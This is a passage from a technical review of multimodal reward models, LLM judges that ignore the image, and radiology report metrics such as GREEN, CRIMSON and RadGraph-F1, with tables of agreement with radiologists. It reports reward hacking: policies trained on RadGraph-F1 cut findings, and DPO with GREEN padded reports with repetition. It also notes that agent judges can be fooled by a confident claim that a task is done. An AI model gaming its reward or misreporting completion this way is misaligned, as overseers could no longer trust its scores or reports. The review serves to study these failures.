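The image affects this loss through the correct box, against which answers are scored. Style gives little indication of which answer is better, because the answers are sets of coordinates. On RefCOCOg, a test of locating objects, LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 55.1% with DPO and to 59.6% with PerPO. Zhu and colleagues also found that removing the image hurt the PerPO model's performance more than the DPO model's. That is partly inevitable, because the PerPO model had more accuracy to lose. PerPO didn't clearly reduce invented content, which appeared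 in 54% of the original model's MMHalBench answers and 57% of the PerPO model's.

### Do newer judges use the image more?

Developers can also use a general vision-language model as the judge, as Yao and colleagues did for charts. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked several models to choose between two answers, with and without the image, and compared the models' choices with those of human annotators.

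| Agreement with people | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |

The image never added more than about 4 points. Zou and colleagues attribute this to a preference for informative answers, those with more explanation and detail. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, usually because the other was wrong. Much of this bias remained when the answers had similar lengths.

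The benchmark is also part of the problem. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so a rule that always picks that answer would score about 68% without the image, higher than any judge in the table. Removing the image should therefore lower scores only slightly on this benchmark. Consistent with this, the image helped more on the pairs where the more informative answer was the wrong choice.

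Judges can also fail to use what they can see in an image. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers, each with a correct answer and a copy containing a false visual claim. They also asked each judge directly about the relevant part of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked 30.5% of the pairs incorrectly, and in more than half of those cases it had answered the direct question correctly. Judges did much better when the false answer also contained bad reasoning, which they could detect from the text.

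Both groups found ways to make judges more accurate. Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one and compare the originals with the result. This raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 66.5% to 75.8%, but agreement was still only 45.3% on the pairs where the informative answer was wrong. Park and colleagues trained a judge to rank correct answers above ones with altered visual claims, which reduced its error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. Since models wrote the altered answers for training, the judge may partly have learned to recognize the alterations, as the POVID models did.

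Judges can react differently to a blank image than to an unrelated one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine judges. The four proprietary judges changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank and 57% of the time when it was an unrelated picture. Four general open-weight judges changed theirs less often for a blank image (24%) than for an unrelated picture (41%). A judge that often changes its verdict when the image is blank may only be detecting that the image is missing.

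Khanbayov and Kurban's main test edits the image to make a false claim true. Suppose a bar in a chart shows 30 and a written solution gives it as 40. They redraw the bar at 40 and check whether the judge's verdict changes. The Verdict Grounding Score is the share of verdicts that change after this kind of edit, minus the share that change after a harmless one. A low score could mean that the judge ignores the image or that it missed the edit, so they also measure how often a judge, given the original image, scores a correct solution above one with a visual error.

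| Judge | Verdict Grounding Score | Errors detected on the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 87% |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 48% |

On one set of science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every error but had a grounding score of zero. Someone relying on the grounding score alone would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't using the image. A detection rate of 65% isn't strong evidence of image use either, because some judges without the image reached up to 64% in small samples, though they should get at most 50%. The averages are also rough, because they weight four test sets equally and two have only 16 and 22 items.

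The newest model in this comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash, used the image the most, which suggests that stronger judges may do better. But VisualPRM-8B, a small model trained to check reasoning steps, came second, ahead of much more capable general models. Judges with higher grounding scores also didn't reliably choose better answers. When choosing the best of several answers about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong one 11% of the time, compared with 42% for VisualPRM-8B. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

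Judges of computer-use agents, which operate software by looking at screenshots, also depend heavily on text. In *OSReward* (2026), removing the agent's written record of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the visual input did. Some of this reliance is reasonable because the record includes typed text that may no longer be on screen. But relying on the record makes these judges easier to fool with a confident claim that the task is finished.

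### Does a policy trained on such a reward model use the image less?

Low image use in a learned reward model probably causes low image use in a policy trained on it, but this is still an inference that researchers don't seem to have confirmed. Khanbayov and Kurban state that they tested the judges, not the training that uses them.

The closest evidence comes from using reward models to select answers, without training the policy. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In three of nine tests, standard reward models selected answers that were worse on average than InternVL2-8B's ordinary answers. Selection with the reweighted reward models helped in all nine. Reinforcement learning would also favor answers that a reward model overrates, but these tests can't show whether the policy would learn to use the image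 less.

Li, Fan and colleagues trained a policy using DPO on pairs of its own captions. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a reward model labeled the pairs. It fell to 41.2% when the labels were random, so the reward model's judgments account for less than half of the improvement. The researchers conclude that the reward model's effect on the policy is still to be shown.

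*Seeing What Should Be Heard* comes closer to measuring how a judge's bias affects a policy, though its models receive both sound and pictures. One judge was supposed to reward visual and audio descriptions equally but rewarded visual ones about three times as often. Training increased the image's influence in the three runs with judge rewards and full results. But ordinary GRPO without such a judge also increased the image's influence, about twice as much as it increased the sound's, so the judge's bias may not have been the cause.

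Benchmark results may not carry over to training. Preference datasets often compare answers from different models or answers with artificial errors, so the text contains many clues about which answer is better. In GRPO, one policy writes all the answers in a group, so their style is more alike and a reward model might have to rely more on the image, but it might also rely on the small differences in wording that remain.

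## How well do automatic report metrics agree with radiologists?

The best reference-based metrics agree fairly well with radiologists when scoring real reports taken from other patients, but much less when scoring reports written by models. In the most detailed test of model-written reports, no metric reliably tracked invented findings like the phantom effusion.

### Scoring one report

Suppose the radiologist's report reads, "Moderate left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. A model writes, "Moderate right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The model puts the fluid on the wrong side and misses the enlarged heart.

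**BLEU-2** measures word overlap:

BLEU-2 = brevity penalty × √(share of the candidate's words found in the reference × share of its neighboring word pairs found there).

Five of the candidate's six words and two of its five word pairs match the reference. The reference has eight words, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 8/6) = 0.72. The score is 0.72 × √(5/6 × 2/5) = 0.41.

**CheXbert** is a small language model that marks each of 14 standard chest findings as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall, computed over the findings marked present. The reference has two such findings and the candidate has one of them, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The labels don't record left or right, so naming the wrong side doesn't lower the score.

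**RadGraph-F1** uses a parser that turns each report into a graph. The nodes are body parts and observations, and the links are relations such as "located at". The reference should give seven nodes and four links, and the candidate five nodes and three links. Four nodes and two links should match. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this metric. The original version averages the F1 for nodes (0.67) and links (0.57), which gives 0.62.

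**RadCliQ** is a linear formula fitted to the number of errors radiologists found in reports. Its inputs are BLEU, RadGraph-F1 and two measures of embedding similarity, including BERTScore, which uses a general language model. Lower scores are better. RadCliQ is computed only from these inputs, not from the reports, so an error affects the score only if it changes at least one of them.

**GREEN** has a 7-billion-parameter language model list the findings that match and the errors, and decide which errors are clinically significant, meaning that they would change how a doctor manages the patient:

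GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors).

If the model counts "no pneumothorax" as a match and both mistakes as significant, the score is 1/3.

**CRIMSON** ignores normal findings and weights the abnormal ones. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, have GPT-5.2 give each finding a weight w of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it affects treatment without being urgent, 0.25 if it is minor, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. Then

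credit for a matched finding = w × w / (w + 0.5 × number of significant errors in its details)

CRIMSON = (total credit − weight of false findings) / weight of the reference's findings.

The moderate effusion has a weight of 0.5, and reporting it on the wrong side halves the credit to 0.25. If mild cardiomegaly has a weight of 0.25, CRIMSON's score is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, which matches GREEN's only by coincidence. A report that read only "No pneumothorax." would still get 0.33 from GREEN but 0 from CRIMSON, which gives no credit for normal findings. False findings can push CRIMSON's score below zero, and a further step keeps it above −1.

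A second candidate shows how these metrics score harmless rewording. It reads, "Moderate fluid in the left pleural space. Slightly enlarged heart. No pneumothorax." The table assumes that every parser and language model reads the texts correctly.

| Metric | Wrong side, missed cardiomegaly | Correct, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
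| GREEN | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| CRIMSON | 0.33 | 1.00 |

BLEU-2 and RadGraph-F1 both prefer the report with the wrong side.

### ReXVal and its borrowed reports

Most claims that a metric agrees with radiologists rest on one dataset, the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. It has 50 studies from MIMIC-CXR with four candidate reports each. Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in every candidate, marked each error as clinically significant or not, and sorted the errors into six kinds: false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons with earlier scans that the reference doesn't make, and missing comparisons.

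The radiologists compared each candidate with the reference text, not with the X-ray, so a true finding missing from the reference counted as an error.

The candidates were real reports about other patients, not the output of a report-writing model. Each was the report in the MIMIC-CXR training set that scored best against the reference on one of four metrics. Such reports can be wrong about the patient, but radiologists wrote them, so they are unlikely to contain the repetition, padding or contradictions that a model might produce. Agreement on ReXVal therefore doesn't show how a metric would behave on text from a policy trained to raise that metric's score.

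The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A common variant, τ_b, adjusts for ties. Without ties, τ = 0.6 means that the metric and the radiologists put 80% of pairs in the same order, and τ = 0.2 means 60%. Baharoon and colleagues calculated this correlation separately for the reports that each of the four metrics retrieved.

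| Agreement on significant errors, ReXVal | Lowest of four τ values | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| CheXbert | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| BLEU | 0.13 | 0.52 |

CRIMSON beats GREEN on two of the four sets and loses on the other two, but with only 50 reports in each set, the differences are well within the margin of error. Adding up CRIMSON's weighted errors without turning them into a ratio did better, at 0.77 to 0.80.

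How the candidate reports were chosen affects the results. BLEU's best figure, 0.52, comes from reports retrieved using BLEU, and its worst comes from reports retrieved using RadGraph.

Each of these figures also comes from ranking reports about 50 different patients, some of whom are harder to describe than others. *RadRef* (2026) found that when all 200 candidates are pooled, the radiologists' error count correlates with report length at τ_b = 0.546. A program that only counted words would therefore appear to agree fairly well with the radiologists. Comparing reports about the same X-ray avoids this problem.

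### Agreement on reports that models wrote

Xu and colleagues built a test closer to real use. They took 208 reference reports from three datasets and had three report-writing models each write a candidate for every report. Radiologists then counted the errors in all 624 candidates. The correlations below are between metric scores and the number of significant errors, with signs reversed where necessary so that positive means agreement.

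| Metric | τ_b, all 624 reports | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| RadCliQ | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| BLEU | −0.03 | −0.09 to 0.02 |
| CheXbert | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.01 |

GREEN agreed best with radiologists, but its τ of 0.18 means it ordered only about 59% of pairs correctly. Reports with higher CheXbert scores tended to have more significant errors, perhaps because sicker patients give a model more labels to match by chance and more opportunities for mistakes. When Xu and colleagues compared only reports about the same study, GREEN's agreement was 0.20, and BERTScore and BLEU rose to about 0.15.

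Agreement is probably lower on RadEval than on ReXVal partly because RadEval's candidate reports are harder to rank. ReXVal's retrieved reports range from nearly right to completely wrong, while RadEval's come from three competent models that often make similar numbers of errors. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer metric that uses a language model to extract findings from both reports, match them and grade the differences. Its agreement also dropped, from 0.79 with total errors on ReXVal to 0.52 with significant errors on RadEval.

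The formula matters as well. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, reran several metrics with newer language models. They used RadEval's findings sections and a second dataset, RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging and has expert ratings from 0 to 5 instead of error counts. These are the results with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Kendall's τ | RadEval, error counts | RaTE-Eval, ratings |
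|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GREEN's errors, added up | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |

VERT, the study's own metric, asks the model for an overall score along with the error counts. The sum of GREEN's error counts agrees best with radiologists' judgments when they counted errors, and poorly when they rated the whole report. A long report with three errors may deserve a better rating than a short one with two, so a metric that matches one kind of judgment may not match the other.

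CRIMSON's weak result on RaTE-Eval is partly unfair, because its rules were written for chest X-rays. But CRIMSON trailed GREEN on RadEval, which consists of chest X-rays, with all three language models tested. Baharoon and colleagues' tests are more favorable. In one, CRIMSON ranked candidate reports as three radiologists expected in all 30 cases, while GREEN did so in 10. However, the same team designed the metric and the cases, and three of the cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan, which the other metrics don't receive.

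### Omissions and invented findings

Xu and colleagues also compared each metric with each kind of significant error, using only reports about the same study. The table gives the metric that agreed best.

| Kind of significant error | Best metric | τ_b | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted finding | SRR-BERT | 0.51 | Yes |
| Poor grammar or readability | RadCliQ | 0.35 | Yes |
| Comparison not in the reference | BERTScore | 0.15 | No |
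| Omitted change since an earlier scan | BLEU | 0.13 | No |
| False finding | GREEN | 0.08 | No |
| Wrong location | BERTScore | 0.07 | No |
| Wrong severity | RadEvalBERTScore | 0.03 | No |

SRR-BERT works like CheXbert but has 55 labels, and RadEvalBERTScore is BERTScore built on a radiology language model. CheXbert had looked harmful in the pooled results, but it came a close second on omissions at 0.50. GREEN reached 0.25.

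The result for false findings is the most worrying for training. GREEN's interval runs from −0.03 to 0.20, so a strong relationship is unlikely. Among three reports on the same X-ray, the metrics gave little indication of which contained more dangerous false findings. Label metrics penalize an invented effusion when the reference has none, but they can't detect false findings outside their list of labels, and a true finding elsewhere in the report can offset the penalty.

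Bologna and colleagues compared the errors that language-model metrics reported with errors that radiologists had marked or the researchers had inserted. The metrics tended to miscount omissions even when their overall scores correlated with expert ratings.

### Which errors matter

Severity can refer to the finding, which a report gets wrong by writing "severe" for "mild", or to the error itself, which can be more or less serious for the patient. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether metrics can tell serious errors from harmless ones. A language model changed one aspect of a report at a time, and clinicians checked the results. In 200 pairs the change was dangerous, such as a 3 cm mass becoming an 8 cm one. In another 200 it was harmless, such as "mass" becoming "lesion". A good metric should score the first group low and the second high.

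| Average score out of 100 | Dangerous change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 |

BLEU and RadGraph-F1 strongly preferred the dangerous changes, and GREEN didn't distinguish between the groups.

The test was harder for overlap metrics than it needed to be, because Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs but deliberately cut it from many of the harmless ones. Changing one word lowers word overlap much more in a five-word report than in a forty-word one, so the cuts lowered the scores of the harmless pairs. The results still show that overlap metrics respond to how much text changed and not to what the change means, but the size of the reversal depends on how the pairs were built.

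In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the same pairs into a yes-or-no test by choosing the best cutoff for each metric. CRIMSON correctly classified 75.0% of the dangerous changes and 80.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 53.5% and 41.5% for GREEN. BLEU correctly classified 19% of each. Reversing BLEU's classifications would have made it 81% accurate, better than CRIMSON, which confirms how strongly the amount of surrounding text indicated the right answer.

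Among general-purpose language models, GPT-5.1 had the opposite weakness to BLEU's. It flagged 98.5% of the dangerous changes but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on both, flagging 91.5% of the dangerous changes and accepting 84.0% of the harmless ones. Splitting the task into two steps, first finding the errors and then judging their seriousness, led GPT-5.1 to accept more harmless changes but Claude to accept far fewer.

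### How far radiologists agree with one another

Radiologists often disagree about which errors matter, which limits how well any metric can agree with them. Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT, a test set of 100 chest and abdominal CT studies. For each study, a language model wrote three versions of the radiologist's report and inserted zero to seven errors, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists, who didn't know where the errors were, read each version against the original. They recorded 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant.

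| τ_b on MetricEval-BodyCT | Significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Between two radiologists | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The radiologists agreed much better on how many errors there were than on how many were significant. RadMatch agreed with them on significant errors about as well as they agreed with each other, but a metric could do better. If each radiologist's count is the true count plus independent noise, a perfect metric would agree with each radiologist better than the radiologists agree with each other. If that noise is roughly normal and the τ between radiologists is 0.40, a perfect metric could reach about 0.56.

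When radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 other studies, most of them with reports by actual models, their main disagreement with it was also over significance. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but downgraded or rejected 25 of 100 errors it rated significant.

ReXVal shows a similar pattern. Corbière and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.81 between its radiologists on total errors. Li and colleagues separated the counts by kind of error and found average correlations between pairs of radiologists of 0.32 to 0.55 for significant false findings and 0.24 to 0.40 for significant errors in severity. For insignificant errors, no average exceeded 0.32 and several were near zero. These are Pearson correlations, which aren't directly comparable with τ, and small counts are noisier than totals. Still, a metric that reproduces ReXVal's totals may not identify the same errors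 as any of the radiologists.

### The same findings in a different style

A reference-based score also depends on how the radiologist worded the reference. One radiologist writes "The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax." Another writes "No acute abnormality" for the same film.

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, measured the effect by having a language model rewrite references in 12 ways, such as shortening the normal findings, adding headings or naming anatomy in more or less detail. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found that only six differed in a way that could change a patient's care.

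In one example, a model's report missed an old, stable nodule but correctly described several normal findings. GREEN gave the report 0.833, the value its formula gives for five matches and one error. With the shortened reference, GREEN no longer counted the normal findings as matches, and the same report scored 0.

Jeong and colleagues then rescored nine report-writing models on four datasets. To measure each metric's sensitivity, they averaged the spread of its score changes over the 12 styles and divided the result by the metric's ordinary variation between models and datasets.

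| Metric | Average sensitivity | Sensitivity to the worst style |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| RadCliQ | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |

CRIMSON is the most stable metric partly because it ignores normal findings, where style varies most. But if a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important statement in the report, and Corbière and colleagues point out that CRIMSON doesn't penalize a report for leaving it out.

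The style of the reference reports can also change which model appears better. On MIMIC-CXR, the model Libra scored significantly better than CheXOne on RadCliQ with the original references. When the references were rewritten in 12 styles, Libra scored significantly worse in six, tied in four and scored better in two. Vocabulary explains some of these shifts. On another dataset, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal", which covers the heart and the center of the chest together, in 59.6% of its reports, while MedGemma used it in 0.7%. With the models' reports unchanged, rewriting the references to use such combined terms raised MedVersa's score by 0.07 and lowered MedGemma's by 0.13.

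Report style differs even more between hospitals in different countries. Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) collected 240 reports from hospitals in six countries for *ReXamine-Global*. They had GPT-4 rewrite each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then insert errors into the rewritten version to create a candidate report. In every country, all six metrics that didn't use a large language model scored the candidates significantly higher against the rewritten reports than against the originals. The seventh metric, which had GPT-4 count the lines that needed correcting, showed no significant difference. A policy could therefore raise most of these scores by learning the reporting style of the hospital that supplied its references.

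### Findings that the reference leaves out

All of these tests treat the radiologist's report as correct. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists instead judged reports against the X-rays. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, wrote ten reports for each of 97 MIMIC-CXR studies. For each of 12 categories, such as pleural effusion or bones, the radiologists marked whether it mattered for the patient and whether the report got it right, got it wrong or left out the finding. They counted a report as acceptable if it got every category that mattered right, and 39.4% of the reports were acceptable.

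The radiologists also judged the 97 original reports and failed 30 of them. Some of these MIMIC-CXR reports may have failed because the radiologists rated only the findings section, so a finding mentioned only in the report's conclusion could have counted as missing. But if even half of the failures were real, a reference-based metric would be comparing about one report in six with a flawed reference. A policy can then lose points for correctly reporting something the reference omits, like the healed rib fracture in the earlier example. If GREEN counted four matching statements and treated the fracture as a significant false finding, the score would fall from 1.00 to 0.80.

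Kontogeorgis and colleagues then compared 14 metric variants with the radiologists' verdicts, using Spearman's ρ, which is the correlation between two rankings.

| Metric | ρ with radiologists' verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| RadCliQ | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
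| CheXbert | −0.13 | −0.34 to 0.09 |

GREEN agreed with radiologists surprisingly well for a metric that has no access to the image. Kontogeorgis and colleagues attribute this to its focus on clinically significant errors. CheXbert again showed no useful agreement. It counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each, although only the pneumothorax is likely to be an emergency.

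The study has some weaknesses. The radiologists could read the original report while judging the others, which may have biased their judgments toward it. The 97 imaging studies were the ones they finished in the time available, not a random sample. A single model wrote all the candidate reports.

These correlations use averages over the ten reports for each study, which is their most important limitation for reinforcement learning. They show that GREEN can identify which patients MedGemma described well. Some of that may be easy, since a healthy patient's report is usually short and simple to match. But GRPO needs a metric that can rank several reports about the same X-ray. The closest evidence is RadEval's within-study comparison, where GREEN's agreement with radiologists was only 0.20.

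## What happens when a report metric becomes the reward?

Training a report-writing model on one metric usually raises its scores on several others. In some experiments, it has also produced reports that are far too short or repetitive. The scores can't show that the model has become better at reading X-rays, because all of these metrics compare one text with another.

A metric can agree closely with radiologists on a fixed set of reports and still make a bad reward, because training moves the policy toward whatever scores highest.

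### How picking the best-scoring report can backfire

Suppose 1% of a model's reports have a defect the metric can't detect. The metric gives each of them a perfect score of 1, but their true quality is 0. The other reports range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the metric measures them exactly. A random sample of 200 reports would contain about two defective ones, and Kendall's τ between the metric and true quality would be about 0.96.

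Now the developers sample n reports for each X-ray and keep the one with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-n, is the simplest way to optimize against a metric.

| Reports per X-ray | Average metric score | Average true quality | Defective reports kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 92% |

The validation result was accurate for the reports the model usually writes, but selection made the rare ones common.

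Ordinary noise is less dangerous. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes the case where a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the two have the same variance, each one-point gain in score raises true quality by half a point on average, so average quality never falls as the score rises. A decline requires errors concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs, as in the table.

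### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured such declines in text models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained other reward models on the labels (most of them much smaller), and optimized policies against those. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true score followed

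best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

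Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly. If p is ignored, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take roughly a trillion. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

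This bound applies to rewards learned from comparisons, so it doesn't directly limit a fixed formula such as CheXbert F1, but more data wouldn't repair that formula either. Nobody seems to have measured a full over-optimization curve for radiology reports. Doing so would require radiologists to score a model's output at many stages of training.

### One model trained on four metrics

Gundersen and colleagues compared four report metrics as rewards. They started with RadVLM, their 8-billion-parameter chest X-ray model, after supervised fine-tuning. They then trained it with GRPO separately on each metric: RadGraph-F1, RadCliQ, BERTScore and GLEU, a word-overlap measure from machine translation.

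| Reward | RadGraph-F1 | BERTScore | CheXbert micro-F1 | CheXbert macro-F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
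| GLEU | 25.3 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made every other measure worse, which Gundersen and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. Even RadGraph-F1 rose less than it did under the other three rewards. This is less surprising given that the policy trained on the "complete" version of the metric, while the table reports the "partial" version. The score the policy was maximizing may have risen much more.

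The way F1 works may explain why the reports lost their findings. If a report has c items, the reference has r, and m of them match, then

F1 = 2m / (c + r).

Adding an item that matches with probability q raises the expected score only if q is greater than F1/2. At an F1 of 0.20, the item needs more than a 10% chance of matching. "No pneumothorax" easily meets that threshold, but "small left basal effusion" may not, even when the patient has one, if the reference must contain the same words with the same links between them. A policy that followed this rule would keep the stock negative findings and drop specific abnormalities. That would fit the fall in CheXbert micro-F1, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm it.

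RadCliQ did much better as a reward, perhaps because it combines several metrics, and a report that exploits one of them tends to score worse on the others. It improved every metric in the study, including some that RadCliQ is computed from. GREEN isn't one of those, so its rise from 29.1 to 32.7 is better evidence than their gains. Padding can't explain that rise, since the reports became shorter.

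None of these metrics uses the image, though, and part of the gain probably comes from copying the hospital's style and reporting its common findings more often. Gundersen and colleagues also applied the RadCliQ reward to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that they had not fine-tuned on X-rays. Its RadCliQ score improved from 1.67 to 1.05, better than the fine-tuned RadVLM's 1.14. Its CheXbert micro-F1, which pools all findings and so depends mostly on the common ones, rose from 35.3 to 47.4. But its macro-F1, which weights each of the 14 labels equally, rose only from 20.4 to 22.3, far below RadVLM's 30.5. The model apparently learned to write like a MIMIC-CXR radiologist without learning to recognize most of the rarer findings.

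### Longer reports through repetition

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, ran into the opposite problem with GREEN. The model CheXagent wrote four reports for each of 80,000 X-ray studies. GREEN or BERTScore scored each report against the radiologist's, and the highest- and lowest-scoring reports became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO and four related methods. When GREEN was used for scoring, the preferred and rejected reports differed in average length by only 6.9%. After DPO on these pairs, the model's reports averaged 140.2 words, 2.5 times their original length, and most of the extra text was repetition.

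Under GREEN's formula, a report with three matches and one error scores 0.75. If the report repeats each correct statement once and GREEN counts each repetition as another match, it has six matches and one error, and its score rises to 0.86.

The training itself was only partly responsible. Hein and colleagues tried many training settings and used GREEN to choose among them, which gave the metric's weakness a second chance to influence the result. They then chose again with a length-controlled version:

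LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(report length / reference length, 1).

They kept the same preference pairs and changed only how they picked the settings.

| Average words per report | Settings chosen by GREEN | Settings chosen by LC-GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| KTO, which needs no pairs | 71.3 | 55.9 |
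| Radiologists' reports | 58.4 | 58.4 |

The second and third rows suggest that developers can over-optimize a metric just by using it to choose between finished models. The third row also shows that a length penalty in the training loss didn't prevent over-optimization when the settings were chosen by GREEN score. In the text experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction also failed to prevent it and may have made it worse.

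Longer reports aren't always a sign of reward hacking. After DPO with GREEN, the average report from CheXagent-2, a newer and smaller model, grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words, close to the radiologists' average.

GREEN usually agrees with radiologists better than BERTScore does, but it wasn't consistently the better reward. For CheXagent, BERTScore produced higher average CheXbert scores with all five training methods. With KTO, the average rose from 47.9 to 51.7 with GREEN as the judge and to 54.6 with BERTScore. Hein and colleagues suspect that this was due to over-optimization of GREEN. For CheXagent-2 the order was reversed, and most of the changes weren't statistically significant. CheXbert is also a weak standard for comparing the two rewards, because it agreed poorly with radiologists in the studies of model-written reports.

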